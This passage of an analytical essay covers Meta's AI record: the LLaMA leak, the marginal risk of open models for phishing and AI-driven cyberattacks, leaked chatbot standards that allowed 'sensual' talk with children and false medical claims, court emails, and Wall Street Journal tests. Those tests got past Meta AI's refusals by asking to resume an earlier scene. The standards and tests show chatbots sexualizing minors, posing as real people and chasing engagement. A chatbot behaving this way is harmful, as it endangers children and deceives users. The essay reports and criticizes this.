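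Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a balance and ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public could not easily get the model, but any malicious person who looked for it could. The Center for AI Safety was more forgiving and said that nobody yet had a good way to share models securely. It suggested encrypting the weights or marking each copy, as film studios do with the discs they send to critics. Meta could also have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers submit prompts, but then they could not have studied the model's internals or retrained it.

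The episode is better described as a release policy with weak access controls than as a security failure. Soares's list requires that the first team to build AGI not leak it, and Meta failed an easy version of that requirement. But Meta had already decided that wide distribution was acceptable, so the leak is weak evidence of how well it would guard a model it wanted to keep private. Pessimists have stronger evidence in Meta's decision to adopt such weak controls despite internal objections, and then to remove them.

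### Alpaca and other early uses

The most influential early use of LLaMA was Stanford University's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted an assistant that academics could study, since the good ones all belonged to companies. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these examples, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

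Five of the students compared Alpaca's answers with those of OpenAI's model without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The team warned that the test was small and narrow, and found that Alpaca hallucinated more than OpenAI's model. For example, Alpaca said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

Stanford put a demo of Alpaca online with a filter for harmful content and a statistical watermark so that others could detect the model's output. It later withdrew the demo, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that Alpaca was taken down because of incorrect information and troubling responses, but they didn't mention the hosting costs. The training data and the recipe stayed public. The team had argued from the start that publishing the rest added little risk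 because the recipe was so simple.

Stanford got LLaMA through Meta's application process, as VentureBeat noted. Alpaca is therefore an example of what the controlled release was for, though people sometimes describe it as a product of the leak. The leak let people whom Meta had not approved use the same method. On Twitter, Yudkowsky concluded from Alpaca that any company selling broad access to its model gives competitors the means to imitate it cheaply, so keeping weights secret does not fully protect what a developer has built.

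Other people made LLaMA run faster and on smaller machines, and Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta used some of these improvements to save money. Presser got the model to imitate Star Trek characters. The senators cited only one real case of misuse, in which someone had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also listed answers about self-harm and crime, and The New York Times mentions Stanford researchers who easily got the system to produce racist text. Those examples show what LLaMA could write when tested, rather than cases of anyone being harmed.

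Critics had expected the leak to have worse consequences. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" (quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, 2023). Phishing means tricking people into handing over money or passwords by posing as someone they trust.

### Marginal risk, with spam as the test case

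Fraudsters were sending messages of this kind long before LLaMA, so a fraudulent message that LLaMA wrote does not by itself prove that the leak did harm. What matters is the marginal risk: the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it. One of their co-authors is Joelle Pineau of Meta, so the company had an interest in the answer. Most of the others work at universities and nonprofits, and readers can judge the method for themselves. Applied to Ladish's prediction, it goes roughly like this:

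1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here a small criminal group runs LLaMA on its own computer and writes thousands of messages, each one posing as a relative in trouble.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. Phishing was already common, and the senators themselves mentioned that criminals had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for phishing campaigns.
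3. List the existing defenses. Email providers filter phishing messages, and Kapoor and colleagues note that these filters can catch them whether a person or a program wrote the text.
4. Look for evidence of added harm. A fraudster can write one fake letter from a son in two minutes. LLaMA's contribution would be to write ten thousand different ones and to answer the victims who reply. The best evidence would be a rise in losses that other tools, ChatGPT above all, cannot explain.
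5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Companies can train their filters on machine-written messages, and can use open models to do so. This helps less on a dating app or in a private chat, where the victim may never see an email.
6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumes that filters keep improving as fast as the models do, and that running a model stays about as expensive as it was.

On this analysis, the first LLaMA probably added little to the risk from bulk email. No one has properly carried out the fourth step for long, personal deceptions like the Tinder case, so the answer could be different there.

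That gap is typical. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven studies of different misuses and found six of them incomplete. The phishing study did not cover existing defenses or provide evidence of marginal risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also lacked such evidence in its discussion of cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish on its own that open models have made things worse.

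They do not consider the marginal risk low for open image generators, which have made it much easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people because users can fine-tune them on a particular person. Victims have already suffered clear harm, and good defenses are hard to find. LLaMA, however, produces only text.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet and does not weigh risks against benefits. They leave out existential risk and mention AI takeover only in a footnote, where they call it speculative. A low marginal risk for LLaMA therefore addresses the concerns of Ladish and the senators, but hardly those of Yudkowsky.

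### Open models and cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence is more worrying, although little of it concerns Llama. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI, in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers use software originally made for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. An AI model carries out the attack, searching exhaustively for openings and learning immediately from what fails. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that this has become cheap because attackers can combine the software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply illicit access to models hosted by their developers.

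The NCSC did not name any model, so nobody can attribute these attacks to Llama. It also did not say how much of the rise came from open models and how much from resold access to closed ones. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The marginal risk here comes from faster, cheaper attacks on a larger scale, with no new kinds of attack. These can still do a lot of harm, since many organizations survived with poor security only because nobody had time to look for their weaknesses.

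In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for one kind of cyberattack, the automated search for software flaws. They said this rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Martin reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The rating may have been right in 2024, but it should not be carried over to 2026.

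Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in 2026 that open-weight models had become extremely useful for several offensive tasks. It cited Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released within about two months of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In an independent evaluation, Kimi was competitive with them on structured security tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

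Actual misuse remains hard to measure. Anthropic has reported on attackers who used its models, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic cannot see what people do with other companies' models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models for that reason. Counts from closed developers therefore probably miss some of the most capable attackers, and the makers of open models usually have no logs to count from.

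*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with the tools people already have. It adds that a comparison on release day would not be enough, and gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The model's better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around its protections, and later fine-tuning by others can weaken those protections further. More than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for better evidence on marginal risk, researchers still have little of it.

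### The case for openness and the worry about precedent

The best argument for releasing weights is that secrecy would have delayed the best-funded bad actors somewhat, but kept most independent researchers from studying a model like LLaMA at all. LLaMA's method and the sources of its training data were public. Touvron and colleagues report that training the largest model took about a million chip-hours. At the $1.80 an hour that Kapoor and colleagues use, that comes to a little under $2 million, not counting staff or failed attempts. A government or a rich criminal organization could pay this, but most university departments could not.

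Those researchers do work that companies may not want to do or may not do well. Kapoor and colleagues point out that studying what happens inside a model requires its weights, as do several kinds of security and safety research. Companies often retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat experiments on them. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. If a handful of companies control all the good models, they also decide what those models will discuss, and one hidden flaw may appear in thousands of products.

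Zuckerberg also borrowed an argument from ordinary software, that open code tends to be safer because more people look for holes in it. The analogy is only partly convincing. When someone finds a hole in an open program, its maintainers publish a fix and responsible users install it. Meta can publish a better model too, but a criminal who prefers the old one will keep using it. LLaMA was also less open than the argument requires, because Meta shared the weights and a description of the training data but not the data itself. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need the data to study where a model's biases come from.

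People worried about catastrophe can accept most of this and still object to the release, because they consider the harm LLaMA did minor compared with the habit of wide release it encouraged. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Meta's competitor Anthropic and less of a pessimist than Yudkowsky, made this argument three days after the leak. He wrote in a newsletter, quoted by CyberScoop, that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each wide release means "rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature". He saw a "race to the bottom", in which Meta used openness to stand out from its rivals.

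The pessimists' version is stricter, since MIRI's standard for an adequate project included closed research and strong operational security from the start. If developers release each model because the last one did no great harm, they will learn that a model is too dangerous only after releasing it. That is tolerable for a product that a company can recall, but released weights cannot be recalled.

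The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* summarizes Zuckerberg's answer to this, which was that LLaMA's abilities were limited, that Google and OpenAI had much larger models, and that Meta would have to reconsider its policy if AI got close to superintelligence. Meta has since written down some limits on open release. So the precedent does not bind Meta legally or technically, and someone can favor releasing a weak model while opposing the release of a strong one.

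It is harder to settle whether LLaMA set the precedent. BLOOM was open before it, and Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons to give models away. But The Decoder credited the "half-published, half-leaked" LLaMA with starting an open-source movement for language models, and how quickly hobbyists took it up supports that. The open models that worry security agencies in 2026 might have arrived without Meta, perhaps somewhat later. The pessimists have a stronger point about how a company would know when to stop. In early 2023 the people at Meta whose job was to raise the alarm did so, and the company released the model anyway, under pressure to catch up with a competitor.

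## The chatbot guidelines: leaked rules and court exhibits

The only public evidence that Meta's lawyers and policy staff objected to releasing LLaMA is what anonymous sources told a newspaper. The evidence on the companion chatbots is better because Reuters obtained the rules that Meta's staff used in training them, and a New Mexico lawsuit later made public emails in which safety staff argued about what the chatbots should be able to do.

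Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz about the rules on 14 August 2025. One described the document, and the other was about a cognitively impaired man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces both articles among the work that won the 2026 prize for beat reporting.

### What the standards allowed

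"GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages. It covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta offered to users aged 13 and older. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

The drafters gave examples of what a chatbot could and could not produce. Horwitz reported these, among others:

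| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or "sensual" conversation with a child; praise of a child's looks | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
| Falsehoods about people | An article claiming that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, with a note that this is untrue | The same article without the note |
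| Medicine | Telling someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals | Definitive advice in words such as "I recommend" |
| Celebrities | Answering a request for a topless Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish | The topless picture |
| Violence | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw; someone punching an elderly person | The man attacking her with it; death or gore |

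The passages on children caused most of the outrage. In one example, an eight-year-old takes off a shirt and asks what the chatbot thinks. The drafters considered an effusive compliment on the child's body an acceptable answer. Horwitz's second article quotes sample dialogue for romantic role play with a minor, which included physical intimacy. The guidelines prohibited calling a child under 13 sexually desirable, but Horwitz does not report what the drafters wanted for older children.

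The drafters knew the claim about crystals was false, but explained that a chatbot could make it anyway because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Chats opened with a general notice that messages might be wrong, much like the disclaimers Meta had relied on for Galactica. A chatbot making a false claim about the royal had to state in the article itself that the claim was untrue. Perhaps the drafters were stricter here because a false claim about a prince can bring a libel suit, even though a false claim about a disease can hurt a patient.

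Horwitz also found that nothing in the document restricted chatbots from telling users they were real people or from suggesting a meeting.

Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz she was puzzled by some of what Meta allowed, such as the passage on race. A platform that lets a user post something offensive is in a different position from a company whose own program writes it. The law on this is unsettled, she said, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

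Meta's drafters had noticed this difference, and it made the chatbot rules stricter in places. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz said he was fairly sure that a user could post a fan picture of Swift with exaggerated breasts, which the standards required Meta AI to refuse. The chatbot rules were looser about children, and Horwitz had no doubt that Meta would forbid a user to speak to a child in ways its standards accepted from a chatbot.

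The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) connects the permissive rules with Meta's hiring of a right-wing activist in response to complaints about "woke AI". The hiring might help explain the exception for demeaning statements, but it would not explain the passages on children, and Horwitz's account of the document does not link it to the rules.

### Permitting an answer and asking for it

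Horwitz explained to Hendrix that employees and contractors used the standards to decide whether a model's answer to a prompt was acceptable. If it was, they would not adjust the model just because the answer was "a little unfortunate". The standards did not tell chatbots to flirt with children, and the drafters wrote that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Suppose a chatbot flirts in 20 of 100 trial conversations with a user who seems to be 14. If the rules forbid flirting, reviewers mark those 20 conversations as failures, and further training makes flirting rarer. If the rules require flirting, reviewers mark the other 80 as failures, and further training makes it more common. If the rules only permit flirting, reviewers mark no failures either way, and the rate depends on the rest of the training.

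A permissive rule matters most when something else already pushes the model toward the behavior. Horwitz said flirting was "fully baked in" to Meta's digital companions, and conversations tended to drift that way unless the user objected. People familiar with the training had told him that Meta's policies treated romantic overtures as a feature of the product. If so, allowing the model to flirt has much the same effect as instructing it to flirt.

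Training could also lead a chatbot to favor behavior that the guidelines only permitted. Developers often have reviewers choose the better of two answers and train the model toward their choices. If both answers are acceptable and reviewers prefer whichever keeps the user talking, they may usually choose the more flirtatious one. It is not publicly known whether Meta's reviewers worked this way.

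The standards are therefore good evidence of what Meta was prepared to leave uncorrected, but not of how often a chatbot said such things to a real child, which depended on the finished product and on how well Meta recognized young users.

### Meta's reply and what it left in place

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Horwitz sent questions in early August 2025, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt or engage in romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta had clear policies for AI characters that prohibited both content that sexualizes children and sexual role play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

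If Stone is right, Meta had two contradictory sets of rules, and the people training the models had the permissive one. Horwitz told Hendrix that the standards were "an operational document", not somebody's loose thoughts on what the guidelines should be. A stricter policy elsewhere in the company would have had little effect if the reviewers were not applying it.

Stone also said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had asked about. Chatbots could still give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. Meta had no comment on the examples about race, the royal, Swift or violence. Stone said the revision was still under way, but the company declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check Meta's account of the changes.

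This partial revision makes the remaining rules easier to interpret. Meta could also have called the rule on crystals or the paragraph on race an error, but it did not. Those rules may be unwise, but they were Meta's policy, at least in August 2025.

Senator Edward Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, called it "inexplicable" that the passage on romantic conversations was ever in the standards. He pointed out that Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms. That makes the example of the eight-year-old odd. The drafters evidently expected that some children that young would be on Facebook or Instagram, or at least that a user might claim to be eight.

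### The New Mexico emails

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram from sexual material and sexual propositions. The state obtained emails and messages between Meta employees about the chatbots through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side can make the other hand over relevant records. Some of them became public on 26 January 2026, two weeks before the trial. The Reuters report on them, also by Horwitz, appears in DZRH News as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

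Most of the messages date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its companion chatbots. In January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic chatbots with the persona of someone under 18. Sinha did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, replied that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

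Sinha and Davis were discussing adults who talk to a fictional minor, whereas the passages in the standards were mainly about users who are minors themselves. Meta's leaders seem to have treated these cases differently, though it is easy to confuse the two when describing the emails.

Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with the safety staff about underage AI characters. In a February 2024 message, an unnamed employee wrote that Zuckerberg thought adults should not be able to interact with these characters "for romance purposes". The employee also wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

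According to another document, a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg thought Meta should frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and be "less restrictive than proposed". He also wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about subjects like sex. The summary does not record him asking for racier conversations with children.

In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the GenAI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two also wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be available to users under 18.

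Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the company's approach to sexualized companions was unwise. In an email among the exhibits, he worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots, asked whether Meta wanted the products "to be known for" that, and correctly predicted a backlash.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Their accounts of his views come from other people, and the claim about parental controls is third-hand, since an employee was recording what GenAI's leaders had said about his decision. Managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument, and GenAI's leaders may have turned a passing remark into an order.

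Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage ones for romance. The documents support his account of Zuckerberg's instructions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. That is slightly generous to him, because the message mentions "at least younger teens", which leaves it unclear whether he meant to include 16- and 17-year-olds.

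However, Stone's defense used second-hand messages as proof of the limits Zuckerberg set, so Meta can hardly dismiss the exchange about parental controls merely because it is also second-hand. Stone's published replies do not address parental controls.

The charge of selective quotation deserves some weight, since the state's lawyers chose the exhibits to win a case. Other messages might show that Meta had a different safeguard in mind, or that Zuckerberg rejected one design for parental controls rather than the idea itself. But Meta helped keep the record incomplete. According to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, the state complained in a motion that the company had refused to produce all of its internal records on the chatbots. Meta's lawyers answered that these were irrelevant to the case and went beyond an earlier court order. Companies often resist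 such requests for ordinary legal reasons, but producing the full messages, which Meta has, would be the best way to answer an unfair quotation.

### The pressure to be less boring

Months before the emails became public, Horwitz had reported a similar account from inside the company. Two people told him that in meetings with senior executives in 2024, Zuckerberg scolded the managers of the generative AI products for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment.

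This anecdote is anonymous, but it is made more credible by the summary of the February 2024 meeting, in which Zuckerberg also wants fewer restrictions than his staff had proposed. Horwitz's sources spoke before the exhibits came out, so they could not have tailored their story to match.

Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the standards reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement, or how much people use the product. Zuckerberg had made a more sympathetic case for the chatbots in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that most people have fewer friends than they would like, and that digital companions could complement their social lives once the technology improved and the "stigma" faded.

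Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, is more suspicious of the motive. She told Horwitz that the surest way to keep people using such a product is to exploit their "deepest desires" for attention and approval. Social media companies have long encouraged more use because it sells more advertising. Meta had put its chatbots in the direct-message inbox, where people are used to hearing from friends. Lee resigned shortly before Meta dissolved the division in late 2023, so she is describing the company's incentives and did not witness the arguments of 2024.

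The business case was less obvious than this suggests. Horwitz told Hendrix that he still did not see how digital companions would make much money, and thought companies were releasing them quickly to find a use for AI that would. Galactica's team and LLaMA's had also been in a hurry, but to catch up with OpenAI in research. With the companions, Meta was looking for a mass market that includes many teenagers.

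### Mistake or decision

Summarizing Meta's position for Hendrix, Horwitz said the company claimed that the language on children "was a mistake" its senior policy people had never really intended to authorize. The record supports that claim for some parts of the standards and contradicts it for others.

Meta deliberately decided against parental controls, unless the employees who described the decision were badly misinformed. They had asked for the controls, and someone above them refused. It is unclear whether that was Zuckerberg or a GenAI manager using his name. The rules on false and demeaning content were also deliberate, because Meta kept them after Reuters pointed them out.

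Meta also appears to have decided to allow romantic chatbot conversations with teenagers. In March 2024, employees were writing about romantic chatbots for users under 18 as a project in progress. In his email, Clegg treated teenagers' sexual use of the companions as a foreseeable result of what Meta was building. Zuckerberg reportedly favored a limit on explicit conversations. If a chief executive asks staff to be less restrictive but to prohibit explicit conversations, they may well write a rule that allows romantic and sensual ones. No published document shows that the standards originated this way, but they fit Zuckerberg's reported instructions better than they fit Stone's description of Meta's policies.

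The example of the eight-year-old is different because nothing in the exhibits suggests that Zuckerberg or any other senior person wanted it, and it would not have brought Meta enough commercial benefit to justify the scandal. A drafter may have extended a rule meant for teenagers without thinking through the consequences, and busy approvers may not have read every example in a document of more than 200 pages. That would be a strange mistake, because whoever wrote the same standards' rule against more overtly sexual descriptions of children under 13 had thought about young children and decided what a chatbot could say to them.

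Meta was also slow to correct the mistake. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages, but the passages on children were still in the standards when Horwitz asked about them in August.

Horwitz's later reporting on fraudulent advertising describes a deliberate trade-off that Meta put in writing. According to an internal document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Nobody has published a comparably plain record of Meta weighing a benefit against harm to children in its chatbot decisions.

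The advertising documents contain a similar disagreement about Zuckerberg. In late 2024 an employee wrote that Meta had asked a team fighting Chinese scams to pause its work following a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Stone replied that Zuckerberg had not ordered the team to disband and had told staff to redouble their efforts. In both cases employees attributed a retreat to Zuckerberg, and Meta's spokesman answered that he had asked for protection. Either Zuckerberg is more involved in these retreats than Meta admits, or managers can stop safety work by mentioning his name.

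The pessimists argue that people in an organization have to notice warning signs and have enough standing for someone to act on them. Meta's staff noticed the signs, and Sinha, Davis and Clegg were about as senior as people in their fields get. The chief executive reportedly sided with them on underage personas, a point in Meta's favor that critics tend to leave out. But the staff who wanted parental controls lost, as the lawyers had lost over LLaMA. An organization can fix a drafting error with better proofreading, but a habit of overruling the people whose job is to identify risks is much harder to fix. The court exhibits are stronger evidence of that habit than the leaked document is.

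### What officials did about the chatbots

Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had written to Meta about LLaMA, wrote again within weeks of the disclosure. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, gave the company until 19 September 2025 to produce every draft and final version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, its enforcement guides and its protections for minors. He also asked who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. The drafts would do much to settle whether the passages on children were a mistake, because they should show when those passages were added and which reviewers saw them.

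Markey again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and sent questions to Meta and several other companies. The agency was studying the industry and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. According to the Illinois Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general also called on major AI companies in 2025 to keep their chatbots from having sexually inappropriate conversations with children.

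New York and Maine had already passed laws requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a real person. New York also requires the bot to repeat this at least every three hours. Meta supported a federal bill that would have banned state regulation of AI, but it failed in Congress.

These letters, questions and disclosure rules cost Meta no money. The sums people now associate with Meta and children came from lawsuits about social media.

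### The verdict, the order and the settlements

The New Mexico case went to a jury in February 2026. In March the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state had asked for. A juror told reporters that the jury had chosen the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal.

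The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* reports that jurors considered whether Zuckerberg, Davis and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had misled users about the safety of the platforms. They also considered what Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, such as how poorly it enforced its ban on users under 13, how common posts about teenage suicide were, and how its algorithms favored sensational content. The state's main evidence came from investigators who had posed as children on social media and recorded the sexual solicitations they received from other users.

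All of this concerns Facebook and Instagram. The verdict is not a finding about chatbots, although the chatbot emails became public through the case. Meta's lawyers had argued that its chatbot records were irrelevant to the lawsuit. The state disagreed when it wanted the records, but Torrez did not need them to make the claims the newspaper lists.

In August 2026 the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, decided the second part of the case and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the money is for treating and preventing mental health problems among the state's young people, which the judge found Meta had helped to cause. Meta must also introduce safety measures for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram over five years, according to Sinkewicz's *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026).

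The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that about $420 million of the fund is for treatment. Meta must improve how it estimates users' ages and try to build a model within two years that is better at identifying children under 13. The judge refused to make Meta change its algorithms, partly because of free speech concerns. The article mentions AI only as a tool for checking ages. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

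Meta agreed to pay the largest sum three weeks later, on 26 August 2026, when it settled with the attorneys general of most states a few days into a trial in California. They had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Newsday reports that New Mexico and Florida are not part of the settlement, because New Mexico had already won its own case and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

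Reports of the amount differ. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put it at up to $17.1 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the agreement and gets $17.2 billion over ten years:

- $11.66 billion in guaranteed installments
- $5.02 billion that Meta owes only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations
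- $75 million for the states' legal costs
- $459 million for a separate dispute about Facebook sharing users' data with outside companies

The often-quoted figure of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta is certain to pay about $12.2 billion of the multistate sum, including $459 million unrelated to children's safety.

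Neither the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) nor Meta (2026) lists a rule about chatbots among the changes Meta has to make. According to the Attorney General, users under 18 get a daily limit of two hours and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from them, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, check ages more reliably and pay for an independent auditor. Meta (2026) highlighted the time limits, the night block, muted notifications during school hours and new controls for parents.

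The time limits may not affect chatbots even indirectly. PPC Land notes that messaging does not count toward the two hours and stays available at night. Meta's companions are in the message inbox, so a conversation with one could fall under the exemption, although Meta had suspended teenagers' access to AI characters by then. The agreement's definition of new competitors excludes companies whose main product is an AI chatbot, so they do not have to adopt the same limits before Meta's become stricter.

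So no published part of the $375 million, the $567 million or the roughly $18 billion is a penalty for the chatbot guidelines, which let chatbots flirt with children. Those sums come from a separate scandal. They are relevant to Meta's general record with young users, and some of the same executives were involved in both scandals. But the pessimists' argument is about how a company handles AI, and the courts have not yet ruled against Meta on that.

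The settlement does not cover claims by private individuals. It also leaves room for claims from state investigations that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, identified in a letter to Meta the day before the judge approved the agreement. PPC Land notes that the agreement refers to this letter without attaching it, so the public cannot tell whether any of those investigations is about chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not have "5-7 years to drag out" their approach to children and teenagers, as social media companies had.

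## How Meta's chatbots behaved in tests and in use

People had to test Meta's chatbots to learn how often the bots flirted with children and whether they ever went further than the leaked standards allowed.

At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals, but also more boring, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Its dullness reportedly displeased Zuckerberg, and Meta loosened the chatbot's limits. People familiar with the decision said the changes included exempting romantic role play from the ban on explicit content.

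### The Wall Street Journal's test conversations

The newspaper's reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with user-made characters over several months. They started in January 2025, after hearing that Meta employees were worried. The reporters gave various ages and set up some Instagram accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds.

Meta AI engaged in sexual role play with those accounts, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It often worked the child's age into the story. Using the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, which Meta had licensed, it also engaged in sexual role play with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. A user-made character presented as a 12-year-old boy promised an adult man that it would not tell its parents they were dating.

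Meta AI often refused at first or suggested something innocent, such as building a snowman. The testers could regularly get past this by asking to return to the earlier scene. The newspaper published examples but no failure rate, so its work shows that such conversations were possible and took little effort, but not how common they were.

The standards allowed romantic and "sensual" conversation with children, but Meta AI went beyond them by describing sex acts. An employee wrote in an internal note that in multiple red-teaming examples the AI "will violate its rules" within a few prompts, even if the user claims to be 13. So Meta did have stricter rules, as its spokesman later insisted, but the chatbots did not reliably follow them. Meta also made an exception for romantic role play, despite staff warnings that it would give underage users access to sexual role play, which makes it somewhat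 harder to tell which behavior broke the rules.

Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025) noted that Meta did not deny the behavior but called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the scenario was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who spend hours manipulating the product.

The complaint is fair about frequency, because reporters looking for a failure will keep pushing until they find one, and most users won't. But "hypothetical" is too strong. People who had worked on the AI characters told the newspaper that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was their main use. A teenager would need no technical skill to state an age and ask the chatbot to continue a scene. The newspaper also reported that its findings matched many of the conclusions of Meta's own safety staff.

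After seeing the findings, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. It also sharply limited explicit audio in celebrity voices. In further tests, Meta AI still often allowed sexual role play when a user claimed to be underage. The new limit seems to have depended on the age in the account and not on what the user typed, so it would not have covered a child who signed up as an adult. A sexualized schoolgirl character that adults could use was still available two months after the newspaper gave Meta transcripts in February.

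Horwitz told Hendrix that he had worked on the project about chatbots and children at both The Wall Street Journal and Reuters. The two best-known investigations of Meta's chatbots therefore share a reporter, which makes tests by other people a valuable check.

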